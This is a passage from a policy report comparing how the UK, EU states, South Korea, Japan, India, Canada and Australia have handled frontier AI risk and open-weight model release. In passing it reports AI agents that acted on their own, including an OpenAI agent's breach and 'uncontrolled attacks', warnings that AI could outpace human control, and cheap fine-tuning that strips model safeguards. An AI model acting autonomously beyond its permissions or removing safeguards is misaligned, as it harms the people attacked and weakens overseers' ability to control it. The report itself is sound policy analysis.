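The government drew neither conclusion in public. The minister defined sovereignty as having "leverage over key parts of the value chain", by which she meant supplying technology that other countries cannot do without. Of the £1.6 billion she cited for sovereign AI, £1.1 billion was for a hardware plan and £500 million for investment in British AI companies. The government had just declined to define a sovereign capability more precisely in its response to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, published on 24 June. It argued that a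 fixed list would go out of date and could reveal the country's weaknesses to hostile states. This approach leaves open whether Britain should rely on open-weight models from abroad, build its own or concentrate on chips.

### Burnham's government

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister in the summer of 2026. Labour stayed in power, and Narayan kept responsibility for AI and gained a seat in the Cabinet. His answers earlier in the year had come from DSIT, but he issued his main policy statement in October through the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government.

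The new ministers talked about severe risk much more than their predecessors had. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Burnham, in his first conference speech as Labour leader, promised to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to develop a global code for AI. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI threats* (Woollacott, 2026) highlights a description of frontier AI as "a question of national security".

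They were less clear about legislation. At the same conference, Narayan argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than people, because copyright law made it illegal to train a leading language model there. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Lawyers told Breese that this overstated the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material may face a lawsuit from the owners, but it is unlikely to have committed a crime. The argument also does not apply to most open-weight models, because companies train them abroad. Getty Images, a picture agency, dropped the training claim in its case against Stability AI, which makes image generators, because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

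On 12 October, Narayan was more willing to consider new laws. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). He also told companies not to release systems whose risks they could not adequately control. This would be a demanding standard for a highly capable open-weight model, because the developer gives up most of its control on publication. But Narayan was appealing to companies, and most of the announcement concerned AI agents that act with little supervision.

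Narayan's written statement to Parliament that day, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), does not mention open weights. He announced possible changes to a cyber security bill, work on ways to verify developers' claims, and plans for responding to serious incidents involving AI agents. A new AI Taskforce, chaired by Lord Vallance and reporting to the prime minister, would lead the wider programme. He also said ministers had spent weeks working with companies and the US government so that AISI could "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. By then, AISI was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

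Access to leading models matters for the government's own security as well as for AISI's research. In two pilots across 18 departments, officials used frontier AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in government software. Narayan urgently extended the programme. A dispute with an American developer could therefore weaken both the government's defences and its knowledge of the risks.

Burnham went further on 30 November, in front of the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other Commons committees. The AI Security Institute (2026) had written to him the day before to warn that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though it remained "highly uncertain" about this. It also said current safety methods had "significant limitations", as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham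 warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

Burnham then proposed four principles for an international agreement:

1. People must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong, and to intervene.
2. Developers must tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage the risks, possibly from inside the companies.
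4. Policy must aim to get the most benefit from AI while reducing the dangers.

Burnham added that developers should concentrate models "in the hands of good actors, not make them available to bad actors", according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). This is the closest thing to a current prime-ministerial position on open release. Taken literally, it rules out publishing a dangerous model's weights, since nobody can check who downloads them. The first principle supports the same conclusion, because no one can step in when a stranger's copy goes wrong. But Burnham did not draw that conclusion or mention open-weight models when he set out the principles. A closed company could also satisfy his remark by checking its customers more carefully.

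AISI's warning about AI that builds better AI also concerns what happens inside the leading companies before they release anything, which explains why the government became more alarmed in November but did not say more about open weights.

Burnham's other reason was the rise in attacks. He told the committee that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined. These reports cover every kind of AI, so they do not show how many attackers used open-weight models. Some of the increase may also come from victims getting better at recognising AI in an attack.

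A week later Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a British law on frontier AI. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports him as saying that a legal duty to test models before release would be counter-productive and could leave Britain without access to the best ones. Officials also feared that creating a regulator could end AISI's early access to American tools. Days earlier, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, had publicly called for testing before release to become normal. Her position differed from Reynolds's, although she could want such a norm without wanting a British law to enforce it.

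### The cyber security bill

The government came closest to regulating AI developers on 19 October, when it tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security duties for essential services such as energy, health and drinking water. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the aim is to understand AI security incidents and stop them from happening again. Ministers would have to consult industry and set the details in further regulations.

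Smith (2026) reads the amendment much more broadly in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion article critical of it. On Smith's reading, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests, and penalise those that refused. If an electricity company built a tool on an open-weight model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier and come under the law.

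Even on that broad reading, the power would depend on an essential service using the model. Suppose a Chinese developer publishes a model that is very good at hacking, and no British power company or hospital uses it. The developer supplies no one the bill protects, but criminals can still use the model against those companies and hospitals. If a hospital does use it, the government might be able to demand tests or tell the hospital to stop, but neither step would remove the weights from the internet. The developer could also ignore a penalty if it had no business in Britain.

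The amendment might still affect some releases. A company that wants British utilities to use its open model would have a commercial reason to test it thoroughly before publishing, when it could still change the model. This would work best for developers such as Meta or Mistral that sell services or have partners in Europe.

On 14 October, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee announced an inquiry that would assess the proposed protections against evidence from developers, former employees and AISI (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). In its first report, published on 18 November, the committee found that the UK had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. It noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. It listed the lack of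 power to halt deployment separately from the weak safeguards for irreversible release. The distinction is useful because an order to halt deployment can work at any time on a hosted service but only before publication on an open-weight model.

### Why ministers have not limited open release

Official concern about frontier risk may have faded in 2025, when ministers talked mostly about growth and the promised bill did not appear, but it did not fade over the whole period after Bletchley. AISI kept its work on weapons and hacking when it changed its name, the government raised security as an objection in Paris, and by late 2026 Burnham was warning about loss of control in terms at least as strong as Sunak's. Ministers had shown little concern about open release to begin with, and had hardly discussed it apart from a cautious passage in February 2024.

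A second explanation is that the concern moved from ministers' speeches to AISI and the NCSC. The record supports this quite well for open-weight models. AISI wrote about their risks in 2025 and measured how far they trailed closed models in 2026. In December the NCSC warned organisations to expect open models with much stronger hacking abilities. Ministers referred questions about dangerous models back to AISI. But for AI risk in general, the explanation no longer holds from the autumn of 2026, when Narayan and Burnham took up AISI's warnings themselves. They repeated its warnings about agents and loss of control but left out what it had said about open weights.

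Moving the subject to technical bodies also limited what the government could do about it, because only ministers can ask Parliament for powers to intervene. When a concern stays with technical bodies, they tend to respond with research and defensive advice.

The third explanation is that ministers took the risks seriously but gave more weight to growth and to keeping access to American models. There is direct evidence for both motives, though from different times. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* described the government's approach as focused on growth, while crediting it with important steps on national security. The fear of losing access became prominent after the American order in June, and Reynolds stated it openly in December. That fear cannot explain why the bill did not appear in 2024 or 2025 unless ministers already held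 it privately.

The fear that a binding AI law would delay model releases has some basis. Smith cites GovAI research that found companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. The EU has a binding AI law and the UK does not, so one could guess that such a law would lead companies to delay or withhold up to four more releases in every hundred in the UK. The comparison is rough, because the EU also has different privacy and competition rules. The UK already receives some models late or not at all, even without a frontier AI law.

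However, the argument about access applies to closed models. A developer can refuse to sell a hosted service in Britain or stop sharing early versions with AISI, but it cannot keep published weights from British users. A rule covering only open release would give companies such as Anthropic, which publish few or no weights, little reason to withdraw. Companies that publish some models and keep others closed, such as OpenAI or Google, would be more likely to do so. Fear of losing access is therefore a good explanation for the missing frontier AI bill but a weaker one for the silence on open weights.

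A lack of jurisdiction explains that silence better. Reynolds said that having rules with no one to regulate was as bad as having all the companies and no rules. Britain has no leading developer of general-purpose open-weight models, so a British rule on publishing them would now bind almost no one. The main exception is biology, where British universities build and publish specialised models. In that field, the government has so far relied on research, funding and plans to screen DNA orders.

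Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, disputes the claim that Britain is powerless, arguing that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in the country. This is convincing for hosted services, whose owners want British customers, but less so for free downloads, because a developer that sells nothing in Britain has no sales to lose. Parliament could set terms for British companies that host copies or build products on them. That would reduce careless use but would not stop a criminal from downloading the model elsewhere.

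### What powers the UK has today

No minister or official body in the UK has a specific power to stop a developer from publishing the weights of a dangerous model. The government's existing and proposed powers cover other things:

| Power or body | What it allows | Effect on publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement Act 2023 | Keeping risky suppliers out of public contracts | None, though a developer may not want to lose public customers |
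| National Security and Investment Act | Intervening in acquisitions that threaten national security | None, because publishing weights is not an acquisition |
| Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Bringing unregulated chatbots under rules on illegal content | None on the release itself; the power concerns chatbots |
| Laws on chemical and biological threats | Protecting against serious incidents | Narayan cited them in January 2026 but did not claim that they could stop a release |
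| AISI | Testing models and advising developers and ministers | Persuasion only |
| Amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | On a broad reading, inspecting and testing critical suppliers of essential services | Indirect, and dependent on further regulations |

Ministers have more control over models that public money helps to create. They could require a company or university to test a model before publishing it, as a condition of a grant, an investment or free computing time. The Sovereign AI Fund has already invested in two British model developers, Ineffable Intelligence and Cosine. Testing conditions would not affect Moonshot or Z.AI, but they would let the government try out a release policy without passing a new law or asking American companies to accept it.

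The business committee has again asked ministers about irreversible release in its report. Governments normally answer a select committee within two months, so a reply is due around mid-January 2027.

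## How other middle powers have received the same warnings

Britain has no law on frontier AI and no leading open-weight developer to regulate. France and Germany come under the EU's AI Act, which covers open-weight models, and France also has an open-weight developer, Mistral. South Korea has an AI law, while Canada, Australia, Japan and India have relied mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures. Security agencies in several of these countries have warned about AI and hacking in general. In Germany, politicians who oversee security have also warned specifically about freely available models.

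All seven governments signed the declaration of the February 2025 Paris summit, which the UK and the United States refused to sign. Özcan and colleagues point out that the declaration endorses open-source AI for the public without treating the most advanced models separately. The seven therefore start from a shared but vague public commitment to openness.

### Open models under the EU AI Act

The Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025. A company that puts such a model on the European market has four basic duties:

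1. It keeps technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.
2. It gives companies that build on the model the information they need.
3. It has a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
4. It publishes a summary of the content it used for training.

Developers are exempt from the first two duties if they publish a model's weights, along with information about its design and use, under a free and open-source licence. Those outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there.

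Many open-weight models don't qualify for the exemption, even though anyone can download them. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude models whose licences allow only research or non-commercial use, or restrict companies with many users. A developer that charges for the model also loses the exemption.

The exemption also ends when a model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers that could spread widely across the EU. The developer must then meet all four basic duties and also evaluate the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft and tampering. The duty to protect the model makes little sense once its weights are public.

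The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. As with the protein models, the estimate is six operations per parameter for each token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count. Developers' own technical reports give the figures for three open-weight models, which the table compares with the EU threshold and South Korea's higher one:

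| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Over the EU's 10²⁵? | Over South Korea's 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek V3, the basis of R1 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | No | No |

DeepSeek's R1 alarmed governments around the world in January 2025, yet the model behind it was trained with about a third of the computing that triggers the EU's presumption. The threshold measures training computing, which is a poor guide to what an efficient developer's model can do. Newer models may well exceed it. A model trained on 30 trillion tokens, for example, would do so if it used more than about 56 billion parameters per token.

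The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold after considering evidence such as the model's abilities and number of users. The Act therefore partly restricts models by capability, regardless of the developer's country. But designation depends on somebody noticing the danger, which may happen only after an open-weight model has been published.

The voluntary Code of Practice comes closest to a rule on release. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess systemic risks, including help with hacking and biological weapons, before putting a model on the market. If they find a risk unacceptable, they have to act, for example by restricting or withholding the model. They should also choose safeguards that are suited to how they plan to release the model and can withstand attacks such as fine-tuning. No known safeguard for open weights can withstand a determined attacker.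 To release a dangerous model's weights, a developer would therefore have to show that the risk was acceptable even with the safeguards removed.

Özcan and colleagues add that the Code acknowledges how hard it is to monitor a model after release. For open-weight models, it emphasizes safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that use them. Developers decide what level of risk is acceptable, but have to explain their reasoning to the AI Office. No Chinese company was on the first list of signatories in August 2025, and Meta had refused to sign. Companies that don't sign still have to comply with the Act, but can show this in other ways.

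Most people who alter a published model fall outside these rules. Under the guidelines, they take on a developer's duties only if their changes take more than about a third of the computing used to train the original. Fine-tuning away a model's safeguards can cost less than $100, so somebody who posts an "uncensored" copy would have used far less computing than that.

*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (May 2025) concluded that neither the EU AI Act nor its Code of Practice dealt adequately with the cyber risks of open-weight models. It appeared before the Code was final, so it is better evidence about the Act than about the finished Code.

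### What the Commission can enforce

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself and require a developer to reduce a systemic risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in the EU or order the developer to withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

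These powers are much greater than anything the UK has, and they work well against a hosted service. But a recall order would not reach already downloaded copies of an open-weight model, and a fine might be hard to collect from a company with no European business. For open-weight models, the Commission has the most influence before publication and over companies that want to sell in Europe.

Developers that put a model on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply, which gives DeepSeek an extra year for the original R1.

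In October 2026 the European Commission requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic after AI systems had carried out uncontrolled attacks, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital policy, urged AI companies to release their newest models only after they had passed safety tests. She was responding to incidents at two companies that sell mainly closed models, but her advice would amount to the kind of pre-release testing the British objectors want if it were applied to open weights.

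### France's interest in open models

France helped shape these rules during negotiations. In November 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for foundation models, the models on which other AI products are built. The three governments wanted codes of conduct instead, at first without sanctions. Mistral was a few months old and had just published its first open-weight model. One of its advisers, Cédric O, who had been France's digital minister until 2022, argued publicly against heavy regulation. President Emmanuel Macron warned that Europe could end up regulating things it no longer produced.

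France did not get everything it wanted. The final Act has binding rules and fines, and its exemption for open models does not cover those with systemic risk. Companies that publish smaller open models are still spared some of the paperwork. The timing and the personal connections suggest that Mistral's interests influenced the French position, but the French government also had wider reasons to want a European AI industry. Germany, which had its own developer in Aleph Alpha, took the same side.

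Mistral has since both accepted and resisted the rules. In July 2025 its chief executive signed a letter from European business leaders asking for a two-year pause in the Act. That same month, Özcan and colleagues noted reports that the company had committed to the Code of Practice. They also found that Mistral had published only a framework for moderating what users type, with no further testing of dangerous abilities. More recently it signed an open letter on American leadership in open weights that opposed "premature restrictions" on such models, according to the commentary site Xpert.Digital. Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft signed too. Mistral keeps the weights of some of its models private, so it is defending its right to choose which models to open.

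French security officials have a direct role in testing AI. In January 2025 France set up the National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA), which brings together the cyber agency ANSSI, the research institute Inria and two other public bodies. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's enterprise department jointly steer it. INESIA has no regulatory powers, and France leaves decisions on general-purpose models to the European Commission.

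In January 2026 the French defence ministry announced a framework agreement that gives the armed forces access to Mistral's models, to run on French infrastructure. A French defence official who wanted to limit open release would have to consider the effect on a national supplier, a problem that a British official does not have.

### Germany's two warnings

Within two months, German politicians described both dependence on American AI and the spread of open models as security risks. Marc Henrichmann, a Christian Democrat who chairs the parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services, took part in both warnings.

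In June 2026, after Washington cut off foreign access to Anthropic's latest models, Henrichmann called reliance on an American decision for access to AI a critical dependency in security policy, as osna.fm's *German Security Experts Warn of Strategic Risk* reports. Germany had not yet had access to Mythos, although the government had been in talks with Anthropic, according to Newswav's *Minister*, a report from the German news agency DPA. A motion in the Bundestag, the German parliament, described the American cutoff as another wake-up call and demanded "AI made in Europe".

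On 3 August, Henrichmann and other politicians from the Christian Democrats, the Social Democrats and the Greens warned about increasingly capable models that anyone can obtain freely, according to *Sicherheitspolitiker warnen vor Risiken offener KI-Modelle* (2026). The first two parties govern together and the Greens are in opposition, so the concern crosses party lines. But these politicians are legislators, and their warning is not government policy.

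The intelligence and cyber agencies issued a less specific warning on the same day. *Behörden warnen vor wachsender KI-Cybergefahr* (2026) reports that the domestic intelligence service and the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) expected the cyber threat from AI to grow as models improved, but also saw opportunities in the technology. n-tv's *Sicherheitsbehörden warnen vor Bedrohung durch mächtige KI-Systeme* (2026) reports their warning alongside the case of an OpenAI agent that had acted on its own. OpenAI could shut that agent down, so the incident is not evidence against open release.

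In November the BSI raised its assessment of Germany's cyber security from "tense" to "tense to critical". BSI's *Summary and assessment of the situation relating to IT security* (2026) attributes the change to AI and to attacks that exploit software flaws:

| Measure | Change from the previous reporting period |
|---|---|
| New flaws and weaknesses | Up 35% |
| Attacks exploiting flaws | Up 48% |
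| Scans for flaws in systems on the internet | Up 57% |
| Score for exposed systems | Up 117% |
| New malware variants spread by email | Down 20% |

These figures differ from the picture in Britain, where experts in early November had not seen attacks rise in line with the number of flaws found. Part of the difference may come from what each country counts. A scan is only a search for a weakness, and an index of exposed systems can rise because companies have connected more devices. The figures also can't show how many attackers used open-weight models. The BSI found that many organisations overestimate how well they can withstand an attack.

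Ministers have drawn a different lesson from these events, that Europe needs its own models. In July Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, responded to an OpenAI agent's breach by urging Europe to build its AI industry faster, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *German Minister Urges Faster AI Self-Sufficiency After OpenAI Test Breach* (2026). The German researchers Cyron and Jitsev go further, arguing that Germany and Europe should build open frontier models because a country that can only adapt others' models stays dependent.

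To pursue both aims, the Centre for Future Generations proposes setting safety thresholds for open release and directing more of European governments' roughly €2 trillion in annual public purchasing towards European open-weight developers. It warns that without the thresholds, one serious case of misuse could discredit openness altogether. The purchasing would give European developers a commercial reason to accept limits on their most dangerous models, but Chinese developers would have that reason only if they hoped to sell to European governments.

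### The German institute's unsettled remit

Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create an AI Safety and Security Institute, more than two years after the country promised to support such bodies. The digital ministry formally announced it on 31 August. The institute began as a small virtual team in Berlin, with staff from the BSI and the Federal Network Agency, and has no regulatory role.

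*Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes a body that has not settled which models and risks it should cover. The Security Council's decision seems to refer mainly to cyber security, while later statements promise a broader remit. Pralle and colleagues want the institute to examine open as well as proprietary models. They also want it to cover specialised models that could cause comparable harm, such as genome models that might help someone design a pathogen, even if these fall outside the AI Act's definition of systemic risk.

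The institute's host agencies could make it harder to get information from companies. The Federal Network Agency helps enforce the AI Act in Germany. A company that shares an unreleased model with the institute may fear that the agency will use what it learns to ask the Commission to act. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute pass on only general findings to its hosts, and nothing about individual developers.

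This problem hardly affects open-weight models, which the institute, like AISI, can test without permission. To do so, it mainly needs staff and computing power. Proposals for its budget range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year, similar to the £66 million a year that Pralle and colleagues give for AISI. They also say that until Germany builds up its own abilities, it will depend heavily on what foreign institutes choose to share.

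### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and sets extra duties for AI used in sensitive areas such as health care and hiring. For any system trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, companies must also assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry.

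Unlike EU law, the Korean law has no exemption for open models, so a Korean company has the same duties whether it publishes a model's weights or keeps them private. But the threshold is so high that it would have excluded all three models in the earlier table. The duties also depend on a company being able to watch its system and respond to incidents, which it can't do with copies that other people run.

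The ministry can investigate a company and order it to stop or correct a violation. A company that ignores the order can be fined up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), but the government has promised not to impose fines for at least a year. Large foreign AI companies must appoint a representative in South Korea, but whether they count as large depends on their revenue and number of Korean users. A Chinese developer that only publishes weights might have no revenue and no Korean users. The Act also excludes AI used solely for defence or national security, so it does not regulate how the armed forces or intelligence services use open models.

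South Korea's AI safety institute, founded in November 2024 inside a public electronics research institute, tests and studies models but does not license them. The country's National Intelligence Service signed the joint guidance on using outside models safely, which does not oppose publishing weights.

The South Korean government also funds open models. In 2025 the science ministry chose five teams led by Korean companies to build national AI models, gave them computing power and data, and encouraged them to publish the results. LG, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage have all released weights from the programme. The ministry therefore sponsors some of the developers on whom it enforces the safety rules, much as French officials have an interest in Mistral. Like British ministers, it could make testing a condition of funding, without waiting for a model to reach 10²⁶ operations.

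### Japan and India

Japan passed an AI law in May 2025, mainly to promote research and use. The government can investigate cases in which AI harms people's rights and give companies guidance, but the law contains no fines and no separate rule for open models. Japanese officials therefore have no clear power to delay a release, although Japanese companies often follow non-binding official guidance.

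The Japanese AI safety institute opened in February 2024, three months after the British one. Its guides to evaluating AI and to red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, cover how to examine a model but not which results should stop a developer from publishing the weights. The UK government's *UK-Japan Frontier Technology Partnership* is more relevant to release. The two countries agreed to protect critical technologies and share information on policies that reduce the loss of such technologies, while supporting open research. A government could apply the same approach to the weights of a dangerous model, but the agreement is about research security in general.

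India leans further towards openness. Its AI governance guidelines of November 2025 list "innovation over restraint" among their principles and recommend relying on existing laws for now. The guidelines give India's AI Safety Institute, announced in January 2025, a role in testing and research. The institute works through a network of universities and other partners and has no power over releases.

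India's government has also treated open weights as a way to catch up. The national AI programme gives computing power to Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru company that has published the weights of several models. One of them, Sarvam-M, adapts an open model from Mistral. Strict limits on open release in other countries could therefore slow Indian developers, even if India imposed none.

### Canada and Australia

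The Canadian and Australian cyber centres signed the June 2026 Five Eyes statement and the joint guidance on using outside models. Neither document includes a request for developers to withhold weights.

Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have regulated high-impact AI systems, but the government said in 2023 that publishing a model as open-source software would not count as making such a system available, because a model alone was not a complete system. Anyone who released a fully working high-impact system would have had duties, even if the system was open. This distinction would have protected researchers, but it fits language models badly, since a downloaded model needs only freely available software to become a working system. The bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025, leaving Canada without a general AI law.

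Canada has an interest in the question because of Cohere, a Toronto company that sells AI to businesses and governments. Cohere has published the weights of several models, mostly under licences that forbid commercial use. Models under such licences would not count as free and open-source under the EU's guidelines. The federal government signed an agreement with Cohere in August 2025 to explore using its AI in public services.

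Australia considered mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI in 2024 but chose in its National AI Plan of December 2025 to rely mainly on existing laws. The plan also provided for an AI Safety Institute, which was "currently being established" in May 2026, according to the Australian Government (2026). Australia's cyber agency had already been giving advice on AI supply chains for some time, so officials had worked out how to use models developed by others before they had a dedicated body to test what those models could do.

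### Agreements between institutes

The UK has signed agreements with several of these countries, and almost all of the work concerns measurement.

The oldest of these agreements include a February 2024 partnership between AISI and France's Inria, and the Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*. The statement announced closer work between the two countries' institutes. The agreement with Australia followed on 25 May 2026. It covers sharing information about new abilities and risks, joint research on testing and managing those risks, and support for the international network of institutes. DSIT (2026) linked it to AISI's research on how quickly AI was improving at complex cyberattacks.

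The UK and Germany issued their joint statement on 30 June 2026, three weeks after Germany decided to create its institute. According to the text in the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce's *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, the two governments will align their research priorities, exchange expertise and share good practice in evaluating AI, including its effects on cyber security. The statement does not mention open weights, thresholds for release or what either government would do if a test found a dangerous ability. In it, Wildberger stressed that the EU's AI Office had its own responsibilities under European law, which leaves Germany little room to promise more. France and Germany announced their own partnership on 17 July. MLex's *Franco-German AI security and development partnership announced* (2026) describes it as covering AI safety and the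 development of a shared voice in the global AI market.

The wider network began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten founding members included the UK, the United States, the EU, Australia, Canada, France, Japan and South Korea, but not India. It has since been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In July 2025 members ran a joint exercise on AI agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber security. AISI reports that they met again in Seoul in July 2026 to continue developing good practice.

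Open weights have made this cooperation easier. For their first joint test in 2024, the institutes chose Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which each could run and examine without negotiating access. Results from different countries are only comparable if everyone tests the same model, and a company can change a hosted model without notice. So the institutes that worry about highly capable open models also need open models for their own research.

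Shared measurement could still affect releases later. A threshold works only if different institutes agree on whether a model has crossed it, and the network is trying to make their results consistent. But agreement on a score does not determine who has to act on it. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3, for example, did not delay the release of its weights. In the EU, the Commission could act on such a result, but institutes in the other member countries outside the United States would mostly have to persuade the developer.

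### What goes with a more cautious position

The eight countries, including the UK, differ in whether they have an established institute, a domestic developer of open models and a close alliance with the United States:

| Country | Institute founded | Domestic developers of open weights | Alliance with the US | Public position on open release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 2023 | None among the leaders | Five Eyes and NATO | AISI warns about highly capable models; ministers seldom mention the issue |
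| Canada | 2024 | Cohere | Five Eyes and NATO | General warnings about AI and hacking |
| Australia | 2026, in progress in May | None among the leaders | Five Eyes | General warnings about AI and hacking |
| France | 2025 | Mistral | NATO | Supports open models within EU rules |
| Germany | 2026 | Black Forest Labs, for images | NATO | Some legislators alarmed; ministers want European AI |
| Japan | 2024 | Several smaller companies | Defence treaty | Promotes AI, with no separate rule for open models |
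| South Korea | 2024 | LG, SK Telecom and Upstage | Defence treaty | Funds open models; same duties for open and closed |
| India | 2025 | Sarvam AI | None | Favours innovation and voluntary measures |

AISI's size and experience probably matter more than its existence, because every country now has an institute or is building one. AISI has repeatedly tested open models and published the results, which gives British officials evidence that most other governments lack. But German legislators raised the alarm before their own institute had formally opened, so a country doesn't need a mature institute to become worried.

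France and South Korea, whose governments buy from or fund domestic companies that publish model weights, have taken a less cautious position. The UK and Germany, which have no leading open-weight language model of their own, have issued sharper warnings. Australia is an exception, because it also lacks such a model but its agencies have issued only general warnings. Having a domestic developer may make a government less cautious, but the influence may also run the other way, because a government that already favours openness is more likely to support companies that publish their models.

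Close allies of the United States are not consistently more cautious either. The Five Eyes members have warned strongly about hacking but have not jointly objected to open weights, and the US government used its 2025 AI plan to encourage American companies to publish open models. Japan and South Korea depend on American protection but have not adopted restrictive rules. The American order of June 2026 pushed allies towards models that Washington could not switch off.

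Eight countries and an uneven public record provide too little evidence to separate the effects of the three possible explanations. Germany does allow a comparison over time. Its alliance, industry and unfinished institute stayed much the same between June and August 2026, but its security politicians shifted their attention from the danger of losing access to American models to the danger of models that anyone can get. Their concern seems to have followed events more closely than any of the three national characteristics.
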